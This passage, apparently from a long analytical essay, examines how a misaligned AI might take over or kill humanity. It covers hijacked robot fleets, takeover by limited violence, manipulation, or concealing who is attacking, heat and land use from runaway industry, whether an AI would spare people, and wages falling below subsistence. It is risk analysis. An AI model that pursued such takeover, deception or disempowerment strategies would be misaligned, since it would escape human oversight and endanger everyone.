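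An attacker might not have to build its own robots if it could hijack ones that customers have already bought. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) looks at civilian robots that might be hijacked, including self-driving cars, delivery drones and household machines. Millions are already in use. If many of them shared a security flaw, an attacker could take control of them with a single software update or hack.

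The paper's worst cases involve hostile states or a misaligned AI. In one example, a coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach puts the million people who live or work nearby at direct risk and disrupts a third of US container shipping capacity. Repairs might be slow if robots had replaced many of the people who knew how to do them.

A million people is about 0.012% of the world's population, and most of those at risk would probably survive. The attacker would have to repeat an attack on this scale thousands of times to approach extinction. It would also get weaker as it went, because people would unplug their robots after the first attack. Hijacked machines also need charging and spare parts, which an attack on ports would make scarcer.

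The danger also depends on what the robots can do. Vermeer and colleagues pointed out that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner is much less dangerous than a hacked humanoid. They recommended specialised machines with no more strength, movement or computing power than their job requires, and suggested that robots accept software updates only through a wired connection at an authorised charging station. They acknowledged that such limits have an economic cost. A robot that can do any household task is worth more to its owner than one that can only clean floors.

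The paper leaves out robots that countries build for war, which would already be armed. Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) describes cheap autonomous systems as transforming important aspects of modern warfare. Some are designed to keep working when an enemy disrupts their communications. This is useful to an army, but it is worrying if the army's AI is misaligned, because machines that can work without contact with their operators would be harder to recall.

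How quickly general-purpose robots will improve is uncertain. *Embodied AI* (2025) notes that models trained in simulations have difficulty adapting to the complexity of the physical world, but also that better software and fewer human bottlenecks could bring rapid growth. Investors expect progress. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* estimates that by mid-2026 companies working mainly on AI models for robots had raised about $7.9 billion, and those working mainly on humanoids $10.8 billion. By then robot arms could use scissors and prepare loose-leaf tea, but an AI that had just killed the electricians it relied on would need robots that could keep an unfamiliar power station running for years.

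None of these works estimates how many people robots could kill. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* says that hardly anyone is studying what robotics research means for catastrophic risk or for AI's ability to sustain itself. It also lists as an open question who is building military robots at scale. On present evidence, robots could plausibly help an AI win a war or keep control after one, but nobody has shown that they could find and kill every survivor.

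### The bombing of Rotterdam

The Existential Risk Observatory thought that RAND should have counted the deaths needed to take control of humanity rather than the deaths needed to wipe it out. People who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. In May 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German aircraft bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's 9 million. If an AI could take control of humanity by killing so small a share of the population, the Observatory argued, it could then bring about extinction by any means and over any length of time.

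The same ratio applied to the whole world comes to about 1.06 million deaths. Conventional weapons could easily kill that many.

However, the figure leaves out some of the harm the Dutch faced. Their army had been fighting for five days and had lost more than 2,000 soldiers, and Germany was threatening to bomb Utrecht next. Including the soldiers raises the ratio to about 0.04%, which is still tiny. A larger problem is that other countries have endured far greater losses. Japan lost about 4% of its people in World War II before it surrendered. The Soviet Union lost about 14% and kept fighting until it won. The same shares of today's world population would be about 330 million and 1.2 billion people. The Observatory admitted that one could question how bravely the Dutch had fought, though it said there were many other examples.

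The Dutch also surrendered to an army that could occupy their country, and most of them expected to live. People who believed that an AI meant to kill them would have no reason to give up. An AI would do better to promise safety or hide who was attacking. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, and many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to an AI. The designers wrote a scenario in which the agents had already spread widely, so the exercises are evidence about how ready officials are for such an attack rather than how likely one is.

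Nobody could surrender on behalf of the whole world. During the Second World War, the Dutch government escaped to London and continued fighting from there. An AI that defeated one country would still face others, some with nuclear weapons. The Observatory suggested that an AI might avoid much of the fighting by manipulating what people believe or by stealing money to hire them. It might then take control while killing very few people, or none, but the Observatory acknowledged that this was speculation and that calculations could do little to settle the question.

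Even if an AI took control, everyone would die only if it stayed in control, stopped needing human workers, and found the people who had never submitted. It would also have to want people dead, or pursue another goal that killed them.

The occupation of the Netherlands, whose army surrendered after five days, partly supports the Observatory. About 140,000 Jews lived there in 1940. The occupiers and the officials who worked for them registered, rounded up and deported them, and about 102,000 (73%) were dead by the end of the war. Control made the killing much easier. But thousands survived in hiding, and Allied armies eventually ended the occupation. People living under an AI that controlled the entire planet would have no outside army to free them, unless another AI took their side.

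A reply under the Observatory's post pointed out that an AI with permanent control would also have no need to hurry, since it could have billions of years. The drone factories that would need 4,000 years to kill everyone would then be fast enough. People in hiding would have to feed themselves and stay hidden for generations.

The four requirements on RAND's list therefore look quite different after a takeover.

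| Requirement | Before a takeover | After a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of causing extinction | Needed | Needed, unless people die as a side effect |
| Control of physical systems | The AI has to seize them | The AI already has them |
| Persuasion and concealment | The AI has to fool people until it is too late to stop it | People may know and be unable to act |
| Survival without maintainers | Needed before most workers die | The AI can keep workers until machines replace them |

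Another reader accused the Observatory of changing the question, since RAND had studied whether particular weapons could kill everyone. The reader wrote that losing control does not make it any easier to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons. That is a fair defence of RAND's calculations, which the Observatory did not refute. The Observatory also overstated RAND's conclusions about pathogens and heat when it wrote that RAND had found all three scenarios highly unlikely. But Vermeer concluded more broadly in Scientific American that it would be very hard for AI to get rid of us all. The Rotterdam argument is a good reply to that, because an AI could first win control and then take as long as it liked to kill everyone.

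The argument still does not show that extinction would follow. The German occupiers could have killed most of the Dutch population but did not, because they wanted its labour and produce and had no plan to exterminate it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI takes control by force. The chance of extinction is then 0.5% if the AI would go on to kill everyone 5% of the time, and 9% if it would do so 90% of the time. RAND's engineering analysis can't show which figure is right, because that depends on what the AI wants and how much it would give up by leaving people alive.

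## What unchecked industrial growth would do to people

An AI that had taken control and had no wish to hurt anyone could still kill people by building factories. Machines give off heat, solar panels shade the ground, and forests and crops contain energy that a machine economy could use. Nobody has seen this happen on a scale that would threaten human extinction, so the evidence consists of physics and arithmetic. These can show how much industry people could survive, but not whether an AI would stop before exceeding that limit.

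### Waste heat

Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, worked out what this would do to a planet whose energy use kept growing. A planet's temperature is steady when it radiates as much energy as it receives. Extra heat warms the surface until the outgoing radiation catches up. For small amounts of heat, their formula is:

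warming ÷ surface temperature = extra heat ÷ (sunlight × share of sunlight not reflected)

Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 1,361 watts per square metre. Earth reflects about 30% of it, and the average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin (15 °C). One extra watt per square metre therefore warms Earth by 288 ÷ (1,361 × 0.7), or 0.3 °C.

Humanity used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of 20 terawatts. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is 0.04 watts per square metre, which warms the planet by about 0.01 °C. The greenhouse gases people have added to the air trap nearly 70 times as much heat. Energy use would have to grow to about 510 terawatts, 25 times its present level, to reach one watt per square metre.

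By this formula, warming the planet by 10 °C would take about 17,000 terawatts. But the formula leaves out effects that would add to the warming, such as warm air holding more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice uncovering darker ground. Climate scientists include these effects when they estimate that doubling carbon dioxide, which traps a little under 4 extra watts per square metre, would eventually warm the planet by about 3 °C. At that rate, nearly 0.8 °C per watt per square metre, 10 °C of warming would take only about 6,000 terawatts.

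Balbi and Lingam compared their formula with a climate model's forecasts for the continental United States and western Europe in 2100. The formula gave 0.36 °C of warming from waste heat, and the model gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C, or around 0.4 °C per watt. This suggests 0.3 is a little low. The comparison doesn't test the 0.8 figure well, because a heated region loses some warmth to its neighbours, while a planet heated everywhere can lose it only to space.

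Energy use would have to double about 8 times from its present level to reach 6,000 terawatts, and only about 10 times to reach 17,000. Even if machines somehow gave off a tenth as much heat, energy use could double just over three more times before producing the same amount of heat.

Warming of 10 °C would be a catastrophe, but it probably wouldn't kill everyone. In very hot, humid air, sweat stops cooling the body, and even healthy people resting in the shade can die within hours. Large parts of the tropics would have such weather, and many crops would fail. Still, Earth was roughly that warm or warmer about 50 million years ago, and mammals lived on it. People could survive near the poles or in cooled buildings, if the AI left them the land and the electricity.

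By Balbi and Lingam's full formula, two more doublings of industry's heat output would raise the warming from 10 °C to about 35 °C, for an average surface temperature of around 50 °C. The extra water vapour would raise it further. Industry could therefore go from killing a large share of humanity to killing everyone outdoors.

People would have little warning. After five doublings of energy use, halfway to ten, waste heat would have warmed the planet by at most 1 °C. The oceans would also delay the warming, because water absorbs a lot of heat for each degree it warms. If energy use doubled every year and the heat mixed through the top 100 metres of the sea, the planet would reach 10 °C of warming about two years later than it otherwise would.

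Boiling the oceans, which happens in some stories about AI, would come much later. It would take about as much energy as Earth absorbs from the Sun in 900 years.

### Farmland and living things

Solar power can also add heat, because panels are darker than much of what they cover and absorb some sunlight that would otherwise have been reflected. The rest of the light they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. In Balbi and Lingam's model, if panels reflect 10% of the light and the planet as a whole reflects 30%, the extra heating equals 22% of the light the panels absorb. A panel that turns a fifth of that light into electricity would then produce about as much extra heat as electricity. Balbi and Lingam warned that the real effects are complicated and that large solar farms can cool some regions.

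Land would limit a solar-powered industry first, because the industry would need people's farmland. The table below assumes that panels produce 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, and that all the energy used adds to the planet's heat. The warming figures become unreliable in the last row.

| Doublings of energy use | Terawatts | Area of solar panels needed | Eventual warming |
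|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.5 million km² (Spain) | 0.01–0.03 °C |
| 5 | 640 | 16 million km² (all the world's cropland) | 0.4–1 °C |
| 8 | 5,120 | 128 million km² (nearly all ice-free land) | 3–8 °C |
| 10 | 20,480 | 512 million km² (the whole Earth, oceans included) | 12–32 °C |

The first five doublings of industry could fit in deserts. After that, growth at the same pace would cover as much land again within one doubling time, and twice as much within the next. People would starve well before the heat could kill them. With nuclear fusion or power beamed from space, industry would need much less land, and heat would become the main danger.

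An AI might also use living things as fuel. Soares wrote in *But why would the AI kill us?* that burning a square metre of the biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight delivers to the same area. He said he was recalling an old calculation, but his figure is roughly right. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, mostly in trees. Burning all of it would release around 2 × 10²² joules, or about 130 million joules per square metre of land. A day's sunlight delivers about 16 million joules per square metre, so the ratio is about eight.

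Burning all of Earth's biomass would power today's economy for about 30 years, or a 10,000-terawatt economy for a little over three weeks. Human bodies hold only about 0.01% of the carbon in that biomass, so an AI would gain almost nothing from using them as material. People are much more likely to die from losing the plants they need than from being used as material themselves.

Soares also warned that Earth would freeze in the dark if an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. He argued that an indifferent AI would take energy from both the Sun and the biosphere, as long as each yielded more than was needed to collect it.

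### How fast industry could double

If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would double every 35 years, or ten times in 350 years. That agrees with an older estimate by Chaisson, cited by Balbi and Lingam, that energy trends like today's would cause about 10 °C of warming in 350 years. An economy run by machines could grow much faster.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how much faster industry could grow with AI. He assumed that AI could do all the cognitive work people do and could therefore operate robots. At present, extra factories are of little use without workers to staff them, so people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. If factories could also make robot workers, nearly all output could go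 into building more factories.

Binder used a method developed by John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could copy itself. With American production methods from 2017 and no new inventions, it would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Making robots and chips ten times more expensive hardly changed the result. If the economy used solar and nuclear power instead of fossil fuels, doubling would take closer to two years than one.

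Growth would be slower at first, because robots and the tools to make them are scarce. Binder expected electricity generation to double in about four years and again in the next two. If the remaining six to eight doublings each took one to two years, the energy use that causes 10 °C of warming would arrive 12 to 22 years after AI became capable enough.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week. They expect three phases of growth, in which AI first directs human workers, then machines build more machines, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom.

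| Doubling time | Basis | Time for 8 to 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 35 years | Energy use growing 2% a year | 280–350 years |
| 2 years | Binder, with solar and nuclear power | 16–20 years |
| 1 year | Binder, with 2017 US methods | 8–10 years |
| 1 week | Davidson and MacAskill, the fast case | 8–10 weeks |

Robot production today is far from unchecked industrial growth. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* found that it doubles about every three years on average. Production of humanoid robots doubles every six months, but from a base of only about 16,000 made in 2025. Shortages of high-precision gearboxes would currently cap humanoid production at around 500,000 a year, which is five doublings away, or about two and a half years at the present pace. Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise that limit.

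Binder's estimate is the most useful of these because he shows where it comes from, but it becomes less reliable with each doubling. His tables describe an economy of today's size, and eight doublings would make it 256 times larger. He argued that minerals would not stop the growth, since mining is only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without slowing the rest. That is convincing for the first few doublings, but at 256 times today's rate, one year of copper mining would produce about 6 billion tonnes, roughly all the copper geologists expect to find in minable deposits. The AI would need to replace copper with more common metals or extract it from ordinary rock. Binder expected technology to change completely within a few doublings. That might solve the problem, but it also makes his tables a poor guide to what happens afterwards.

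The weekly figure seems much more speculative to me, because it depends on kinds of manufacturing that nobody has demonstrated at scale. It would also require the AI to move ore, build power plants and get rid of heat thousands of times faster than any industry has.

Binder also considered what would happen if machines could not do every job. He argued that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before labour ran short. An AI's need for human workers would therefore protect people during the early growth, when the heat is still harmless, but that need might be gone by the time the heat became deadly.

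He was describing an economy that people still own, and he thought it could give everyone the living standards of a wealthy American. The owners could stop it from growing before the heat became dangerous, but an AI that had taken control would stop only if it had its own reason to.

### What it would cost to spare people

In his Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt argued that an AI with all the power would give up almost nothing by keeping people alive. He estimated that protecting them would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and that it would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources it would eventually control. Even a very slight preference for keeping people alive could therefore be enough for the AI to spare them.

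The fraction is so small because he assumes that the AI will go on to settle other galaxies. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach, so a delay reduces how much the AI can settle, but this process takes billions of years. A month is about one part in 120 billion of ten billion years.

The delay depends on how fast the AI's industry grows and on what it spares. Suppose land limits its growth, and it leaves all farmland and pasture alone, about a third of the world's land. It would have two-thirds as much industry as it could have had, which puts it a little over half a doubling behind. That is seven months if industry doubles every year and four days if it doubles every week. Faster growth would kill people sooner, but it also shortens the delay that sparing them would cause.

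Keeping the whole planet cool would take longer. The AI might have to stop expanding on Earth after five doublings instead of ten and do the rest of its growing in space. At one doubling a year, that could delay it by five years. Greenblatt's estimate of a month therefore fits an industry that grows much faster than Binder's, or one that moves people into shelters and ruins the planet anyway. Even a five-year delay would be only half a billionth of ten billion years.

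*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) uses a similarly tiny fraction to argue for the opposite conclusion. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere for Earth to asking Bernard Arnault for $77, about the same fraction of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't hand it over unless he wants to.

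Yudkowsky was answering people who think that Earth is safe because the solar system is so large, and his argument works against them. An AI with no interest in people would gain a little by taking the last of the sunlight and would lose nothing it cared about. His argument doesn't show that an AI would have no interest in people, and he said it wasn't meant to. One commenter pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, so it is wrong to assume he never gives money away. Another objected that people would be asking the AI to leave them something they already have, which seems a smaller favour than a gift.

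Greenblatt and Yudkowsky therefore agree that sparing people would be very cheap. They disagree about whether an AI would care about people even slightly.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI might spare people out of slight kindness. He guessed that killing them would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, respecting other people's gods and treating fictional characters well. Christiano thought AI systems would probably have messy preferences too. Because killing people would gain an AI so little, even a weak preference for keeping them alive, or for getting rid of them, would determine whether it killed them.

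Soares replied that his post was only about a truly indifferent AI. He thought it moderately likely that a real AI would care a little about something like humans. But he expected it to build its own improved version of them, and he didn't count that as letting people live. A reader of Greenblatt's notes raised a similar doubt, arguing that developers who could make an AI care about actual people would probably have prevented the takeover.

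This last objection seems too strong. An AI that cared about people a little, and about other things much more, might take over and still leave people alive. But Soares is right that caring a little is not enough unless the AI cares about the right thing. Neither side has much evidence about what a superintelligence would care about.

Greenblatt also thinks other parties might compensate an AI for keeping people alive. For instance, the AI could meet aliens who care what happens to humans. Whether this would happen is even harder to check than the AI's own preferences.

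### When a small motive would fail

A slight preference for keeping people alive may not save them if the AI is impatient. Greenblatt counts an AI as impatient if it would lose much more than a millionth of what it values from a month's delay. Businesses often treat money a year from now as worth about 5% less than money today. An AI that valued its future in the same way would lose about 0.4% from a month's delay, or 4,000 times Greenblatt's figure. He noted that such an AI would also be less interested in a takeover that took years to benefit it, and more willing to accept a deal from people.

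Competition between AI systems could also make it risky for them to be kind to humans. Suppose two AI systems of equal size are racing for control, and only one of them spares the farmland. By the earlier calculation, its rival ends up with 1.5 times as much industry and may win the war. An AI without rivals would give up only a billionth of everything by sparing the farmland, but this one could be destroyed. Christiano thought this kind of competition was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. The two systems could agree to spare the farmland, but each would have to trust the other. Soares did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI would quickly gain a decisive lead.

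An AI might also fail to spare people even if it slightly preferred to. Greenblatt observed that people and organisations almost never act on tiny priorities, even those needing very few resources, because arranging anything takes effort. A company might slightly prefer not to kill the frogs in a pond it is about to drain, but nobody there has the job of moving them. He thought that an AI managing a huge industrial expansion might be better than people at acting on such small preferences, and that this kind of neglect was plausible but unlikely.

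Christiano's and Greenblatt's arguments assume an AI that has at least a slight wish to keep actual people alive, is patient, has no dangerous rivals and acts on its small preferences. Soares's and Yudkowsky's arguments assume an AI that takes everything useful and has no such wish, though it doesn't have to be greedy from the start. Yudkowsky argued that companies make more money from AI systems that pursue hard problems relentlessly, and that even a lazy AI might build a more ambitious successor to do its work.

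### People in shelters on a ruined planet

Even an AI that wanted to keep people alive might not preserve the world they live in. Greenblatt wrote that an AI with a very weak motive might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people in a shelter. Preserving Earth would take more resources than sheltering people, though probably under a billionth of the AI's total. Scanning people's brains and running them as computer programs might take only a trillionth. He counts that as death unless the person consents or would accept it on reflection.

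A shelter for everyone would need a lot of power by present standards. Yudkowsky calculated that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for all of humanity. If crops grown under lamps turned 2% of the electricity into edible calories, feeding everyone would take about 40 terawatts, twice the total power humanity now uses. An AI with 10,000 terawatts could supply that with 0.4% of its power.

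If the AI sheltered people, almost nobody would have to die, but people would lose control of everything, including their air supply. Most wild animals and plants would be gone, and nobody could leave the shelter and live off the land if the AI stopped protecting them.

The AI might also shelter only some people. If it wanted to preserve humanity but did not care about each person, sheltering a few thousand would be enough, and the rest of the 8.3 billion could die when the crops failed.

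## Whether people could be priced out of food, land and energy

People could also lose their farmland through legal, voluntary deals, while they still governed themselves and the law still protected them. An AI firm might offer a farmer three times what her land earns from wheat, then cover it with solar panels. If enough farmers accepted, food would become expensive, and people who had lost their jobs to machines might be unable to afford it.

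This kind of displacement could happen without a misaligned AI, because the firm's systems could be doing what its shareholders want. A misaligned AI with its own money could bid for land in the same way.

No economy has had machines that can do every job, so the evidence comes from economic models. These models can show what would happen to wages under certain assumptions, but not whether those assumptions will hold.

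### Trade with a better worker

Economists often answer fears about automation with comparative advantage, the principle that even a party that is less productive at every task can gain from trade. Both sides can gain when each concentrates on the work for which it gives up the least other output. Here is an invented example with a person and a robot.

| | Repairs in a day | Or reports in a day | Reports given up for each repair |
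|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Robot | 20 | 100 | 5 |

Suppose a person can do two repairs or write one report in a day, while a robot can do 20 repairs or write 100 reports. If they trade one repair for two reports, the person can spend the day on repairs and swap them for four reports, instead of writing only one herself. The robot gives up two reports for each repair, instead of the five it could have written in the time the repair would take. Both are better off, even though the robot is better at both tasks.

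She may still not earn enough to eat. Her repairs are valuable because a robot that is mending pumps can't write reports at the same time. But *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that if an employer can add another robot, a person's work is worth at most the cost of the robot time that would replace it. In this example, that is a tenth of a robot's day.

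### When robots need the same land

Suppose a robot costs $20 a day and makes 20 repairs in that time, a person makes two, and there is plenty of spare land. No employer will pay the person more than $2 a day. If robots also do the farming and a day's food costs $1, she can live on her wage, though not well.

Now suppose robots multiply until they have used up the spare land, and competition between AI firms raises the rent to $1 per square metre per day. Each robot needs one kilowatt of power, which takes about 25 square metres of solar panels at the output assumed earlier. By Yudkowsky's figures, growing one person's food under lamps takes five kilowatts, or 125 square metres of panels. Ordinary farming uses about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person.

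| | Land to spare | No land to spare |
|---|---|---|
| Daily cost of a robot | $20 | $40 ($15 for the machine, $25 for land) |
| Most the person can earn in a day | $2 | $4 |
| Cost of a day's food | $1 | At least $125 |

Her wage has doubled, and she still gains from trade, since writing a report would earn her only 40 cents. But a day's pay now buys enough food for about 46 minutes.

Better technology might let her afford food. If food production wasted no energy, her food would take only the 100 watts her body runs on. Solar panels covering 2.5 square metres could supply that, at a cost of $2.50 a day. However, better robots would also let firms pay more for land, so whether she can eat depends on whether food production improves faster than robots do.

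Owning land would protect her completely, as long as she kept it. Rents high enough to starve tenants would make her rich. With 250 square metres, she could use half to feed herself and rent out the rest for $125 a day.

### What the models predict about wages

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for Epoch AI, makes this argument with a standard economic formula. AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace people in every kind of work. The formula is:

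output = technology × labour^a × capital^b × land^c

The exponents add up to one. A worker's wage equals the extra output from adding one more worker, and AGIs count as workers. Nobody can make more land, so as the number of workers and machines grows, each worker has less land to work with and adds less output.

Barnett didn't estimate the exponents. The table uses 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. The labour figure is roughly labour's share of income in the United States.

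| Change | Wage compared with today |
|---|---|
| 1,000 times as many workers, with the same capital | 6% |
| 1,000 times as many workers and 1,000 times the capital | 50% |
| The same, with technology twice as productive | 100% |

In the top row, wages crash because there are too few factories and roads for all the new workers. Barnett thinks this could happen soon after AGI arrives, since the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge task. But AGIs could help build factories and invent better technology, so he thinks wages might rise for many years.

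In the long run, he expects technology to run into physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stopped improving, the growing number of AGIs would keep pushing wages down. In the past, starvation set a floor on wages, because when workers died, the survivors became scarcer and could demand more pay. AGIs would remove that floor by filling the vacancies.

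Barnett guessed that human wages had about a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. These odds don't come from the formula. With the exponents in the table, scarce land alone would only halve wages if the economy had 1,000 times as many workers and machines. That could kill people living on $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, but most workers in rich countries would survive it. The formula assumes that industry can easily find substitutes for land. If it couldn't, wages would fall further.

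Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages. In his model, a person's pay depends on how much computing power it would take to do the same work. That amount stays the same however many computers there are, so wages don't collapse, and the average wage ends up higher than before AGI. But wages stop growing while the economy continues to grow, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. He cites an estimate that the world's computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴ operations a second. If a human brain performs 10¹⁸, his highest estimate, everyone alive today would contribute less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total.

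Restrepo and Barnett disagree because they make different assumptions about scarcity. In Restrepo's model, computing power can grow without limit, and each extra computer adds as much output as the one before. The model has no fixed supply of land that could make food expensive. It therefore supports the conclusion that people could lose almost all their economic influence, but not that they would starve.

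Automation could also make land cheaper. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, found that when automation makes goods cheap, land rents rise only if the economy devotes fewer resources to making those goods. Suppose an economy has $100 of resources and uses $60 to make automated goods. If people value land as much as what the other $40 is used for, total rent is also $40. If automation cuts the total cost of making those goods to $10, rent rises to $90. But if lower prices lead people to buy so much more that production uses $70, rent falls to $30.

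Song disclosed extensive use of AI tools and wrote that the proofs still needed a final check by hand, though this result is simple enough to follow with arithmetic. It applies to an economy where making automated goods takes no land. If machines need land for solar panels, as in the example above, AI firms bid directly against people for it. Song's result is a good reason to doubt that cheap goods always make land expensive, but it offers little reassurance about an industry that uses large areas of land.

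### Living without wages

People without wages can still buy food if they have income from investments. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that wages will collapse but most people will still be much better off, partly because of such income. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in the outcome, but retired people already live on investments. In the model from *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), capital income partly protects wealthy low-skilled households.

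Most people own too little capital for it to keep them from being priced out. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites a Gini coefficient above 0.9 for US share ownership, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. In the paper's model, people keep a substantial share of income if even some essential tasks still require human work, because those tasks limit how much the economy can produce. If machines can do all the essential tasks, almost all income goes to the owners of physical capital, such as computers and robots.

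Governments could tax those owners and give everyone a basic income, or they could give everyone shares in the machines, which economists call universal basic capital. Growiec and his colleagues think either could greatly reduce inequality. Payments from shares would grow along with the machines, while a basic income would need a rule to keep it growing. Growiec and his colleagues also think people should not be able to sell the shares. Otherwise, someone could sell hers to pay a debt and leave her children with neither wages nor capital.

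The tax could be very low, because a large machine economy could feed everyone with well under 1% of its energy. So the main danger is that nobody able to collect the tax would want to.

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) see hope in the large payments that nearly every developed country already makes to people whose labour employers don't value highly, including many elderly and disabled people. But they worry that democracy and the welfare state may have flourished partly because industry needed healthy, educated workers who could strike. They suggest that people could make an equivalent threat if each citizen owned some machines and a switch to turn them off, though they acknowledge that the idea might sound cartoonish and that a bad design could be very dangerous.

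### How states and markets could stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they need them. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and most get their money by working. Governments need people to pay taxes, administer the law, and serve in the army and police, and even a dictator's soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd.

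If AI took over this work, the pressure to serve people would weaken without anyone planning it. A company that kept human managers might lose customers to one that replaced them with AI. A government that refused to automate its army might fear a neighbour that had automated its own. AI firms could spend profits lobbying for fewer restrictions. Each decision could seem sensible to the people making it, and each AI could follow its instructions.

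Kulveit and his colleagues compare a government that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. They also argue that redistribution would shift the problem, because people living on government payments would depend on such a government for their safety. It could threaten to stop paying them, and they could no longer threaten to strike.

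Oil states are better evidence for a loss of influence than for mass death. Saudi Arabia's citizens have few political rights, but the state spends heavily on them. Norway, a democracy, uses its oil money to pay for public services. But oil states still need some people, including engineers, police officers and soldiers, so they can't show what a government would do if it needed nobody.

The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even get richer, but lose control over where the economy goes. If AI systems owned 1% of all capital and doubled their holdings every year, while people doubled theirs every ten years, then after 20 years people would be four times as rich as before but own only about 0.04% of all capital. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI systems have outbid them for land and energy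 or because firms no longer find it profitable to maintain the supply chains people depend on.

Growiec and his colleagues describe a similar split. An AI economy could grow alongside a human one as long as the AI systems respected human property. But the two economies might come into conflict over land, energy or minerals, and a capable enough AI could then take everything. When they compare policies, they assume that this doesn't happen, so their results can't show how likely it is.

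Property rights depend on somebody enforcing them. *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* notes that ownership is often an entry in a database run by a state or company and backed by the state's power to use force. AI systems that traded with each other would also benefit from secure property rights, which might make them reluctant to seize people's property. But they could respect only each other's property, as European settlers in North America did when they honored one another's deeds while taking land from the people who already lived there.

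Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people would fight back. He argues that *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and his colleagues, includes feedback that makes things worse but leaves out feedback that would slow the process, such as organised opposition. This is a fair criticism of any scenario in which billions of people go hungry without resisting. Kulveit and his colleagues do discuss protest, but they expect AI surveillance and autonomous military units to make it much less effective. Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would make people safe, since he thinks it could bring major social conflict.

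### From poverty to extinction

Kulveit and his colleagues write that permanent disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction", because people need substantial resources to flourish, but they don't estimate how likely extinction would then be. Woodhouse reports in *The Slow Way* that David Krueger, one of those colleagues, put the chance of extinction above 50%. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats AGI concentrating the world economy and breaking democratic institutions as a tail risk, meaning a severe but unlikely outcome. The economic models above can't settle this disagreement.

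For most people to starve, wages would have to fall too low to live on, people would have to lose or lack property, and governments and charities would have to stop supporting them. Barnett guessed that there is a two-in-three chance of wages falling that far in the next 100 years. Suppose that is right, and that property and public support each have a one-in-five chance of failing. If the three failures are independent, the chance of all three is about 2.7%. But one event, such as AI systems gaining control of governments, could cause both property and public support to fail. If those two always fail together, the chance is about 13%.

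Even then, some people would survive because they don't depend on money. A family that eats what it grows can live through a collapse in wages if it keeps its land. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, live by hunting, fishing and gathering and take no part in world markets, so nobody can outbid them. To kill them, somebody would have to attack them, take the island or make it uninhabitable.

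## What ended the Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans spread into Europe. In the usual comparison with AI, a more capable species took the game animals and the good land, and the Neanderthals died out without anybody planning it.

The Neanderthals' extinction is a good precedent only if competition with modern humans caused it and AI would resemble those humans in the ways that mattered. Specialists disagree about whether competition was the cause.

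### How one population can starve out another

Ecologists often describe competition between two populations with the Lotka–Volterra equations. For population 1, the equation is:

dN1/dt = r1 × N1 × (1 − (N1 + a12 × N2) / K1)

- N1 and N2 are the sizes of the two populations, and dN1/dt is how fast N1 is changing.
- r1 is how fast population 1 grows when it has plenty of everything.
- K1 is the carrying capacity, the number of population 1 that the land could support if population 2 were absent.
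- a12 is the overlap. It measures how much of population 1's living one member of population 2 uses up, compared with one more member of population 1.

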